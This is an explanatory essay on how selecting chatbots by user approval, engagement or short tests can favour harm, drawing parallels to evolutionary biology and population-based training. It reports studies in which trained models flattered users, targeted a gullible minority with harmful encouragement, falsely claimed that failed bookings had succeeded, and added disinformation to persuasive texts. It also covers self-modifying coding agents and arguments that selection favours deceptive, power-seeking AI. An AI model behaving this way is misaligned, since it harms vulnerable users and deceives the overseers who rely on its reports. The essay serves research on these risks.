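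A harm lowers an immediate rating only if the user notices it, dislikes it and connects it to the model before giving the rating. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study of how often this happens. The team, led from Anthropic, searched conversations with the company's own chatbot, Claude, for those that could lead a user to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the model, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's values. They call this disempowerment potential.

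Language models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to lead to false beliefs and other problems, on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for false beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. These rates are rough because more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

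The same team then rated over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was still above average if the user had come to hold a false belief, but well below average if the user had acted or made a moral judgement against their own values.

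The case summaries suggest why. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and many regretted it immediately. In another group of about 50, people had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of the theories, but most still believed them and expressed no regret. They had no reason to report a harm, because they thought they had discovered something true.

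Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the classifier recognised misguided actions largely by expressions of regret, which made low ratings in that group almost certain. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for personal advice might also rate more generously, although the pattern was similar across subject areas.

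The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models, though it would be expected if each release pleased users but somewhat impaired their judgement. Another possible explanation is that as models fail less often at basic tasks, fewer people leave ratings about such failures, so personal conversations make up more of the sample.

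A reward model trained to favour more than what users like may do better than thumbs ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 synthetic prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. In the notation used earlier, $\rho$ was close to zero on these prompts, which is better than the negative value suggested by thumbs ratings but still gives no protection against disempowering replies.

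### A fault that affects few users

Even when users do object to a harm, their objections may not show in an average. Suppose a fraction $h$ of conversations involves some harm, users approve of those conversations at rate $a_h$, and they approve of the rest at rate $a_0$. Overall approval is then

$$A = a_0 + h\,(a_h - a_0)$$

The harm lowers the score only if $a_h$ is below $a_0$, and the drop is proportional to how common the harm is. If a harm is as common as severe reality distortion in Claude (0.076%), 80% of other conversations get a thumbs up, and every affected user gives a thumbs down, approval falls by 0.06 percentage points. To distinguish a candidate with this fault from one without it at two standard errors, a developer would need about 3.5 million ratings of each. A one-week trial on a small share of users might not collect that many.

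Training a model on the same ratings carries a different risk, because the model learns from individual conversations, whereas a developer comparing finished candidates sees one average for each. The model can therefore learn to behave differently with the users who reward a harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from language models that played the users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in.

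When that minority was only 2% of users, the model still learned to recognise and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The simulated users' descriptions hinted at which of them were gullible, but the team got the same result with other cues. They measured the checkpoint with the highest reward because they expected a developer to choose it in practice. Its scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. A developer who picked the checkpoint by user approval and used those benchmarks as a safety check would have released it.

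The team tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. The benchmark scores improved, but the harmful behaviour barely declined. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and built in the minority's preference for encouragement. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Estimates of related groups vary widely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies that put people prone to delusional thinking at 5 to 15% of the population, while OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its users. Neither figure measures how many people would reward harmful encouragement.

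### Facts the rater cannot check

Users can also approve of a harmful reply because they lack the information to object. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model got poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would find out eventually, but only after giving the thumbs up, so ratings collected later could reveal problems that immediate ratings miss. The team then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is harder to detect, since a human assistant might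 ask the same thing.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the same problem in competitive markets. They used two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news events. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by a language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the simulated people's comments. Choosing the better of two is very weak selection, at most 0.19 nats by the formula for best-of-$N$.

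Both methods made the models more persuasive. With the second, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, and Qwen's posts beat theirs in about 57.5%. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the new texts for harmful content, with the following results for the second method:

| Share of texts with harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
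|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so the model faced no penalty for inventing details. El and Zou note that real buyers could use outside knowledge to penalise such inventions, which might weaken the effect.

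The headline figures exaggerate the result somewhat. The paper's summary lists a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama, and the rise comes from a Qwen model that was trained by the other method and gained only 2.4 points in votes. Some of the relative increases are also based on very few texts. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. The strongest result is the increase in Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49.

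When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by demographic attributes such as age and income instead of by biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These results suggest that selecting for persuasion reliably favours exaggeration and divisive language, while its effect on outright falsehood depends on the audience.

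In one test, real people read pairs of product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result. This confirms that the persuasion carries over to humans, but the test didn't measure whether they would have spotted the misrepresentations.

False posts and campaign statements also harm people who never rate them. A reader who enjoys and shares a false story gives it a good score, but that score doesn't reflect the harm to people the story later misleads. Giving raters more time or better information would therefore not fully solve the problem.

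### Engagement and slow harm

Return visits seem a more reliable measure than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, since they reflect what people do over days or weeks. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of selecting for return visits at Chai, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company trained a reward model on millions of users' conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the conversation going. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

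With the largest training set tested, picking the best of four drafts lengthened conversations by about 50%. Across all the experiments, the largest gain in conversation length was 70%, and retention rose by more than 30% in tests that followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. These gains came from choosing among a few drafts, without changing the chatbot's parameters. The team proposed judging a chatbot by conversation length, how often users asked for a different reply, star ratings and retention. A conversation that left a user worse off would have scored just as well on these measures unless the user also liked it less.

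In the simplest version of the training labels, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as not engaging if it was the last in the conversation. A reply that answered the user's question and left them with no need to write back would therefore have counted as a failure. Selecting chatbots by such a score works against those that help people finish a conversation, even if nobody at the company intends that.

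Following users for longer does not solve this problem if the developer measures only whether they come back. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot returns as reliably as one who finds it useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In either case, a developer who counts conversations or hours gives extra weight to users who are doing badly.

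A person who gradually sees less of their friends may never connect this to a chatbot, and so never report it in a rating or complaint. Researchers also have trouble seeing this harm. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not observe harm that builds up over many conversations. They also noted that people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. A developer who selects models by return visits would record such a person only as a lost user, just like someone who left because the replies were dull.

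## What evolution shows about short-run and long-run success

A chatbot can please its users for weeks and still harm them later, and a developer who selects models by approval or return visits would miss the harm. Biologists have studied a similar gap between short-run and long-run success for decades, and have described several ways it can arise, using both theory and experiments. An organism's present reproduction corresponds to the immediate reward, and the fate of its lineage over many generations corresponds to the long-run outcome. But long-run success in biology means persistence, which is different from safety, since a virus can persist for centuries while making people ill.

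### Effects that come late in life

Most animals deteriorate with age, which is puzzling if natural selection keeps improving them. The biologist Peter Medawar gave the basic explanation in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952). Even animals that never aged would die of accidents, predators and disease, so fewer would be alive at each later age. A gene that causes harm only late in life therefore hurts few of its carriers, and most of those have already passed it on. George Williams added in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence* (1957) that selection can favour such a gene if it also helps early in life. He imagined a mutation that hardens the bones during growth and the arteries in old age.

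William Hamilton (1966) put the idea into mathematics in *The Moulding of Senescence by Natural Selection*. In a population of constant size, the weight that selection gives to survival at age $a$ is proportional to the reproduction still to come:

$$\sum_{x > a} l_x m_x$$

Here $l_x$ is the chance of living to age $x$, and $m_x$ is the average number of offspring at that age. The weight stays at its maximum until the first offspring and falls to zero after the last.

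Suppose a bird has an 80% chance of surviving each year and breeds equally well every year from the age of one. Then $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%, of its expected offspring come after age 20. A gene that kills every carrier just after it breeds at age 20 reduces expected lifetime reproduction by 1.2%. If the same gene also raises breeding by 2% in every year up to then, its carriers leave about 0.8% more offspring than other birds, and the gene spreads.

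In the running example, how a candidate would affect its users after the one-week test does not influence whether it becomes the next parent. Sycophancy fits Williams's account well, because it pleases people immediately and any damage to their judgement or friendships comes later.

Experimenters can move the cutoff, however. When Michael Rose (1984) bred fruit flies only from eggs laid by older females, later generations lived longer. Selection was as strong as before, but it now acted on a later part of life.

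### Parasites and the hosts they need

A developer might object that a product which harms its users will lose them, so harmful models should die out. Biologists used to believe much the same about parasites. Levin (1996), in *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites*, describes the old view that a fully evolved parasite would not harm the host it needs to survive and spread. In the early 1980s, evolutionary biologists largely abandoned it for models of how infections spread. These measure a parasite's success by $R_0$, the number of new infections that one infection causes when nobody is immune:

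$$R_0 = \frac{\tau H}{\mu + b + g}$$

Here $\tau$ is the rate of transmission, $H$ the density of hosts, $\mu$ the rate at which the parasite kills its host, $b$ the rate of death from other causes, and $g$ the rate of recovery. If these rates are independent, the harmless parasite does best, since a lower $\mu$ gives it more time to spread. But a parasite that multiplies faster may both spread better and make its host sicker. If transmission rose with the square root of $\mu$, for instance, $R_0$ would be highest at $\mu = b + g$, and the most successful parasite would kill half of the hosts it infects.

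The best evidence in Levin's review comes from myxoma virus, which people released to control rabbits in Australia and Europe. The deadliest strains killed rabbits before mosquitoes or fleas could pick up the virus, while very mild strains caused too few skin lesions to spread well. The virus became less deadly but stayed more harmful than the weakened strains scientists could make in the laboratory. Levin knew of no experimental test of the predicted trade-off in any other animal or plant disease. *The germ theory revisited*, a more recent article, also cites laboratory work on rodent malaria and studies of HIV in support of the theory.

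By the same reasoning, losing users limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it. If flattery brings people back, selecting models by return visits will favour more flattery until the extra flattery drives away as many users as it attracts. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 may have been near that point, because it had not caused an outcry like the one over its successor.

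Levin and Bull (1994), in *Short-sighted evolution and the virulence of pathogenic microorganisms*, proposed a mechanism in which harming the host doesn't help the parasite spread. Microbes go through many generations inside one infected person, and mutants that grow better there take over even if they can never reach another host. For example, the bacteria that cause meningitis usually live in the nose and throat and spread in droplets. A mutant that can invade the fluid around the brain faces no competitors and only modest defences, but it can't spread from there to another person. Much the same is true of poliovirus in the nervous system, because the virus normally spreads from the mouth and gut.

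Levin called the evidence for both cases mostly circumstantial and described a test. Microbes from the site of the symptoms should differ genetically from the strain that started the infection and grow better than it at that site. HIV is a third candidate, since the virus keeps evolving during the years before AIDS develops. Lythgoe, Pellis and Fraser (2013), in *Is HIV Short-Sighted?*, modelled competing strains of HIV within and between hosts. They found that the effect on virulence across the population depends on how fit the different strains are within the host and which ones mutation can reach.

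Training and checkpoint selection also act at two levels. Training adapts a model to a reward model, much as microbes adapt to one body, and a later test with users can rule out the result. Meta's test ruled out version 12 of its social chatbots, which scored unusually well with the reward model but lowered depth of engagement. Such a test helps only if it measures something that the reward model missed. In the biological case, the patient falls ill even though the mutant strain dies out.

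Some harm is unrelated to selection. The bacterium that causes botulism lives in soil, and Levin points out that killing people who eat badly canned food can hardly explain why its toxin evolved. A harmful trait in a model could likewise survive many rounds of selection because it has no effect on the score, or because it comes with another trait that raises the score.

Levin also argues that parasites should become milder the more they pass from parent to offspring, because parasites spread this way depend on their host's survival and reproduction. Experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a virus that infects it confirmed this, although Levin wanted to see similar tests in animals. The equivalent for a chatbot would be selecting it by a score that depends on how its users fare.

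### Adapting to extinction

Selection can also drive a population extinct. Kalle Parvinen's *Evolutionary Suicide* (2005) analyses mathematical models in which a viable population adapts until it can no longer survive. This can happen when a trait helps its carriers outcompete their neighbours but reduces the number of individuals the environment supports, so the population shrinks as each new variant replaces the last.

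Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) showed that, in a broad class of models, evolutionary suicide requires the population to drop abruptly to extinction when the evolving trait reaches some value. If numbers fell smoothly towards zero, the few remaining individuals would have hardly any neighbours to outcompete. The trait would lose its advantage, and selection would favour variants that grow well in an almost empty environment. An abrupt drop can occur in a species that needs a minimum density to find mates. Competition keeps favouring the trait until the population falls below that density and collapses.

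For a developer, this suggests that how a harm grows matters as much as its size. If it grows gradually and users notice, lower scores could reverse the direction of selection in time, but if nothing shows until a threshold, scores will stay good until the round when the damage occurs. The combined changes behind the GPT-4o update of April 2025 may have crossed such a threshold. However, Parvinen's result is about populations whose members compete for shared resources, and nobody has shown that a lineage of AI models behaves the same way.

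### Good years and one bad year

When conditions vary, a lineage's growth over time depends on the product of its yearly growth factors. The relevant average is therefore the geometric mean:

$$G = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right)^{1/T}$$

where $g_t$ is the factor by which the population grows in year $t$. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches certainty. A few enormously successful outcomes raise the average, and almost all the others end in extinction.

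Compare a steady type that grows by a factor of 1.10 every year with a risky type that grows by 1.3 in nine years and shrinks to a tenth of its size in the tenth:

| | Steady type | Risky type |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of yearly growth | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Geometric mean of yearly growth | 1.10 | about 1.006 |
| Size after nine years, starting from 1 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Size after ten years | 2.6 | 1.06 |

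The risky type has the higher arithmetic mean and does better in every year but one. If bad years came at random, with a 10% chance each year, 59% of five-year trials would not include one.

A wild population has some protection from this mistake. If the two types began in equal numbers, the steady type would still make up 18% of the population after nine years and would rise to 71% after the crash. A developer who keeps only the top scorer would discard the steady type after the first year, before the crash.

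The geometric mean applies only where effects multiply. Minor harms to separate users mostly add up, so the ordinary average is the right measure for them. Effects multiply when each round builds on the last, as with a model's inherited traits or the public's trust in a product. In those cases, if the factor for any year is zero, the overall result is zero, however good the other years were.

### The bacteria that were behind and won

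Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, which had passed 50,000 generations by 2011, provides the clearest measurement of a gap between short-run and long-run success. His laboratory regularly freezes samples that it can later revive. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria from generation 500, when several genetically distinct groups were competing. They picked two clones carrying mutations that later took over the population (the eventual winners) and two from groups that later died out (the eventual losers).

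All four clones were 13 to 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. At that rate, the winners would have disappeared within about another 350 generations. To test whether they had merely been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each clone and let them evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original experiment. After the first beneficial mutation had spread, the winners' descendants were still about 4.5% less fit than the losers' descendants. By the end, they were 2.1% fitter on average ($P = 0.024$).

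Part of the explanation is a gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils. Both groups had a beneficial mutation in it, at neighbouring positions in the protein. A later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, raises fitness by about 9% in the ancestor. It worked just as well with the winners' version of *topA* but gave little or no benefit with the losers' version. Six of the 20 clones descended from the winners had *spoT* mutations, compared with none of the 20 descended from the losers.

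An experimenter who had kept the fittest clone at generation 500 would therefore have chosen the wrong lineage, though the eventual loss would have been small. Woods and colleagues stress that the result is probabilistic, since some descendants of the losers beat some descendants of the winners. They also studied only four clones from one population, chosen because their fate was known. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, short-term fitness largely but not entirely predicted long-term outcomes. Early success is therefore probably a fair guide to later success in most such contests, but it does not guarantee later success in any particular one.

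Selection can also favour the ability to adapt when an experiment makes lineages compete on it. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates very easily and works as a switch, which let the lineage's descendants adapt again each time they had to change states.

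### Choosing coding agents by their descendants

Machine-learning researchers have run into the same problem with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it read, edit and run code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents rewrite their own programs but kept the language model fixed. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on coding benchmarks instead of requiring a proof.

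The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of every later agent that can still edit code. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent agent from the archive. The parent analyzes its own test results, proposes a new feature and builds it into a modified copy of itself. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of children it has, but never reaches zero. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

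On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have ended that line at the first of them, and population-based training that copies only the current leaders runs a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and it did worse. But their method still assumes that a better benchmark score indicates a better ability to improve, which they call a key assumption.

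Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption. They define an agent's clade, a term from biology, as the agent together with all its descendants. An agent's value as a parent is then the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. (This form assumes that the search picks out the best agent correctly at the end.) Since nobody can know this value in advance, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of every clade member so far:

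$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade}}$$

For each clade, it then draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates, and it expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. This gives clades with few results a chance to produce more.

To check the estimate, the team compared it with the best score that any of an agent's descendants had reached. They left the agent's own results out of the estimate, along with the whole branch that contained the best descendant, so that the measure could not predict itself. They did the same comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, a system that always modifies the best agent found so far, using each agent's own benchmark score as the prediction. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents with more test results:

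| Correlation with the best descendant's score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score (Darwin) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade's pooled score (Huxley) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

By the earlier formula $\rho\,m_N$, picking the best of 20 would improve the best descendant's score by about 0.5 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.285, and by about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.778. With the unweighted correlations for SWE-bench, the gains would be closer, at about 0.8 and 1.0.

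Measurement error may account for some of the weakness of an agent's own score. A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points, and many agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are tested on fewer. Pooling a clade's results reduces this error, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so testing each agent on more tasks might close part of the gap. The correlations also appear to come from separate trees grown by the three methods, which makes the comparison less direct.

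The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA all started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 task evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine had reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. SICA's best agent reached 50.0%, but SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a larger advantage in processor time, using 517 hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, partly because it ran tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of the unseen tasks in a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the original tasks.

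Both projects concern long-run performance, not safety. $U$ counts solved programming tasks, so a clade whose agents solved more tasks would rank higher even if they wrote insecure code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which they ran in isolation and with time limits. The theory behind the clade measure also assumes that only the final agent counts and that every test can start afresh. Neither assumption holds for a product that people use throughout its development.

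A developer could in principle replace $U$ with a measure of safety. But in the running example, 19 of the 20 candidates never have descendants, so most clades would contain a single model. Training one more round of 20 models from each of just five candidates, in order to compare them, would add 100 models. Wang and colleagues spent only about $5,000 on all their experiments because their agents share fixed language models, and training new language models costs far more. Even with the extra models, a clade's score would reflect only the harms that the safety measure could detect.

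### Whether natural selection applies to AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will literally undergo natural selection because they will meet the three conditions it requires: variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully variants propagate. He expects competing companies and armed forces to adopt whichever systems work best and to hand more decisions over to them because their rivals do. He thinks this pressure will favour systems that deceive people and gain power, since selfish variants tend to outcompete altruistic ones. To counter it, he proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

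The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that meeting the minimal conditions for natural selection doesn't make selfishness likely. In their view, evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and it becomes less so as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose the traits they want. Developers could select for docility and obedience, and a ruthless market might reward them for it. They do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning, that the danger could be grave if AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another.

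Whether selection makes AI models selfish depends mainly on who sets the selection criterion, and how freely. The 20 candidates in the running example meet the minimal conditions for evolution by selection, because they vary, inherit traits from their parent and differ in whether they become parents. But those conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich have the stronger case on this point, since selfishness does not follow from selection alone when people decide what counts as success.

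But domestication is a weak guarantee of long-run safety. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many of the dogs have trouble breathing. People also chose to release the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, based partly on what users liked. Neither result required the animal or the model to be selfish. In Eicher's simulation, too, harmful beliefs spread only because they scored well on the test. Even if Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness is wrong, his point about competition still matters, because commercial pressure can narrow the criteria developers feel able to use.

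### What developers can do that natural selection cannot

Natural selection acts on a harm only after it has affected survival or reproduction, whereas developers can foresee a harm and reject a model before anyone suffers from it. This is the most important difference between evolution and checkpoint selection. But foresight helps only if it affects the decision, and OpenAI's early discussions of sycophancy had not led to a release test for it.

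Developers can also change what they select for, as Rose did with his flies. OpenAI did this when it promised to let problems of personality and deception block a release. Such changes work best against harms that somebody has already identified. People may have no reason to look for a harm that, like the botulism bacterium's, is unconnected to anything the developer rewards.

The third advantage is that a developer can return a stored checkpoint to service years later, much as Lenski's laboratory revives frozen bacteria, whereas an extinct species is gone. Zhang and colleagues kept a full record of their agents' changes partly so that they could reverse them. Schmidhuber and colleagues automated such reversals in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which periodically undoes any series of self-modifications that has not raised the long-term rate of reward. In *Self-Improvements in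 Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that changes to the program around a model are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model itself.

Reverting to an earlier model becomes harder the later a harm appears. Suppose one release in the running example introduces a fault whose effects become clear in the eighth month. By then the developer has released two more models, both descended from the faulty one. Returning to the last sound version would give up three rounds of improvements, and a developer under commercial pressure might prefer to patch the current model. Restoring old parameters also doesn't help people the model has already harmed or remove copies that others have downloaded.

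## How often to select, and over what horizon

The developer in the running example chooses among 20 candidates every quarter, using a test that follows users for one week. Shorter rounds give the developer more chances to improve the model but leave less time for the consequences of each choice to appear. Machine-learning researchers have measured this trade-off in population-based training, which can select hundreds of times in a single training run. Researchers have also proposed short horizons as a safety measure, since a model that isn't rewarded for later effects has no incentive to bring them about.

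### Population-based training step by step

Population-based training tunes hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, while training is still under way. A common version works as follows:

1. Start a population of models with different hyperparameters and train them all in parallel.
2. After a fixed number of training steps, score every model.
3. Replace each model in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random model from the top 20%, including its parameters and hyperparameters.
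4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. Resume training, repeat from step 2 until the run ends, and keep the best model.

The selection interval is the number of training steps between comparisons. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 models for 400,000 steps and let them copy one another every 2,000 steps, which allowed up to 200 rounds of selection. A developer who selects once a quarter would need 50 years to complete 200 rounds.

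The method often works well. On a set of three-dimensional games, it averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search that used the same number of models. But Jaderberg and colleagues call it "inherently greedy", and they found that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck on mediocre solutions.

### Why frequent selection is greedy

The clearest example of this greediness involves the learning rate $\eta$, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A high learning rate lets training explore widely, but it also keeps the parameters jumping around any good solution they approach. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which improves the score immediately but makes a better solution elsewhere harder to reach. People who tune the rate by hand therefore usually keep it high for much of the run.

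Population-based training tends to lower the learning rate too soon. A model whose rate has just dropped scores well at the next comparison, so the method replaces weaker models with copies of it, and the copies whose rates drop again do best in the following round. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They trained 50 networks and compared them every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes through the data. The method began lowering the learning rate at the start of the run. New networks trained with the resulting schedule classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule that held the rate steady until the 30th pass.

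The researchers measured accuracy, which was what they wanted, but they measured it too early. A developer who selects chatbots by user approval has this problem in addition to any gap between approval and safety.

Dalibard and Jaderberg addressed this problem by judging some networks by how fast they improve. Their method copies such a network, trains the copy with the hyperparameters of a greedier group, and compares how fast it improves with how fast other copies improved from a similar accuracy. It assumes that whichever improves faster will end up more accurate. The resulting schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. The drawback was that 18 of the 50 networks were used only to evaluate the others.

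### Selecting at several speeds

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) studies the selection interval and describes two ways frequent selection can make a population collapse. In hyperparameter collapse, settings such as the learning rate shrink round after round because each reduction brings a quick gain. In diversity collapse, repeated copying leaves a population of nearly identical models.

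The method divides 32 models into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Within each group, the worst quarter copies the best quarter as usual. The next-worst quarter can copy better models from other groups. A model that copies from a slower group takes both parameters and hyperparameters, but one that copies from a faster group takes only the parameters and keeps its own hyperparameters, so a learning rate that has collapsed in the faster group can't spread to the slower one.

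Doulazmi and colleagues tested this on five tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move. They compared it with ordinary population-based training, which selected every million steps, and with random search, in which 32 models trained separately and never copied one another. The table gives the reward of the best model, averaged over the middle half of seven runs:

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Ordinary method, 50 million | Several speeds, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | Ordinary method, 1 billion | Several speeds, 1 billion |
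|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, the ordinary method led random search by 15% after 50 million steps. Over the next 950 million steps it hardly improved, while random search more than doubled its reward. By the end, random search was ahead on every task except Hopper. Anyone comparing the two at 50 million steps would have picked the wrong method for Walker2D and, by a tiny margin, for HalfCheetah. In one run on Humanoid, the ordinary method stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues note that a model can get stuck in poor solutions to this task, such as running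 on one leg, because it would have to do much worse before it could do better.

To separate the two kinds of collapse, they repeated some of the experiments with fixed hyperparameters, so that selection could only copy parameters. The ordinary method could still do worse than models that never copied one another, which suggests that the loss of diversity hurts performance on its own.

Selecting less often usually helped, but the best single interval depended on the task. It was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Most of the longer intervals also beat random search, which never selects. The version that used several intervals matched or beat each single-interval version in final performance and usually learned faster.

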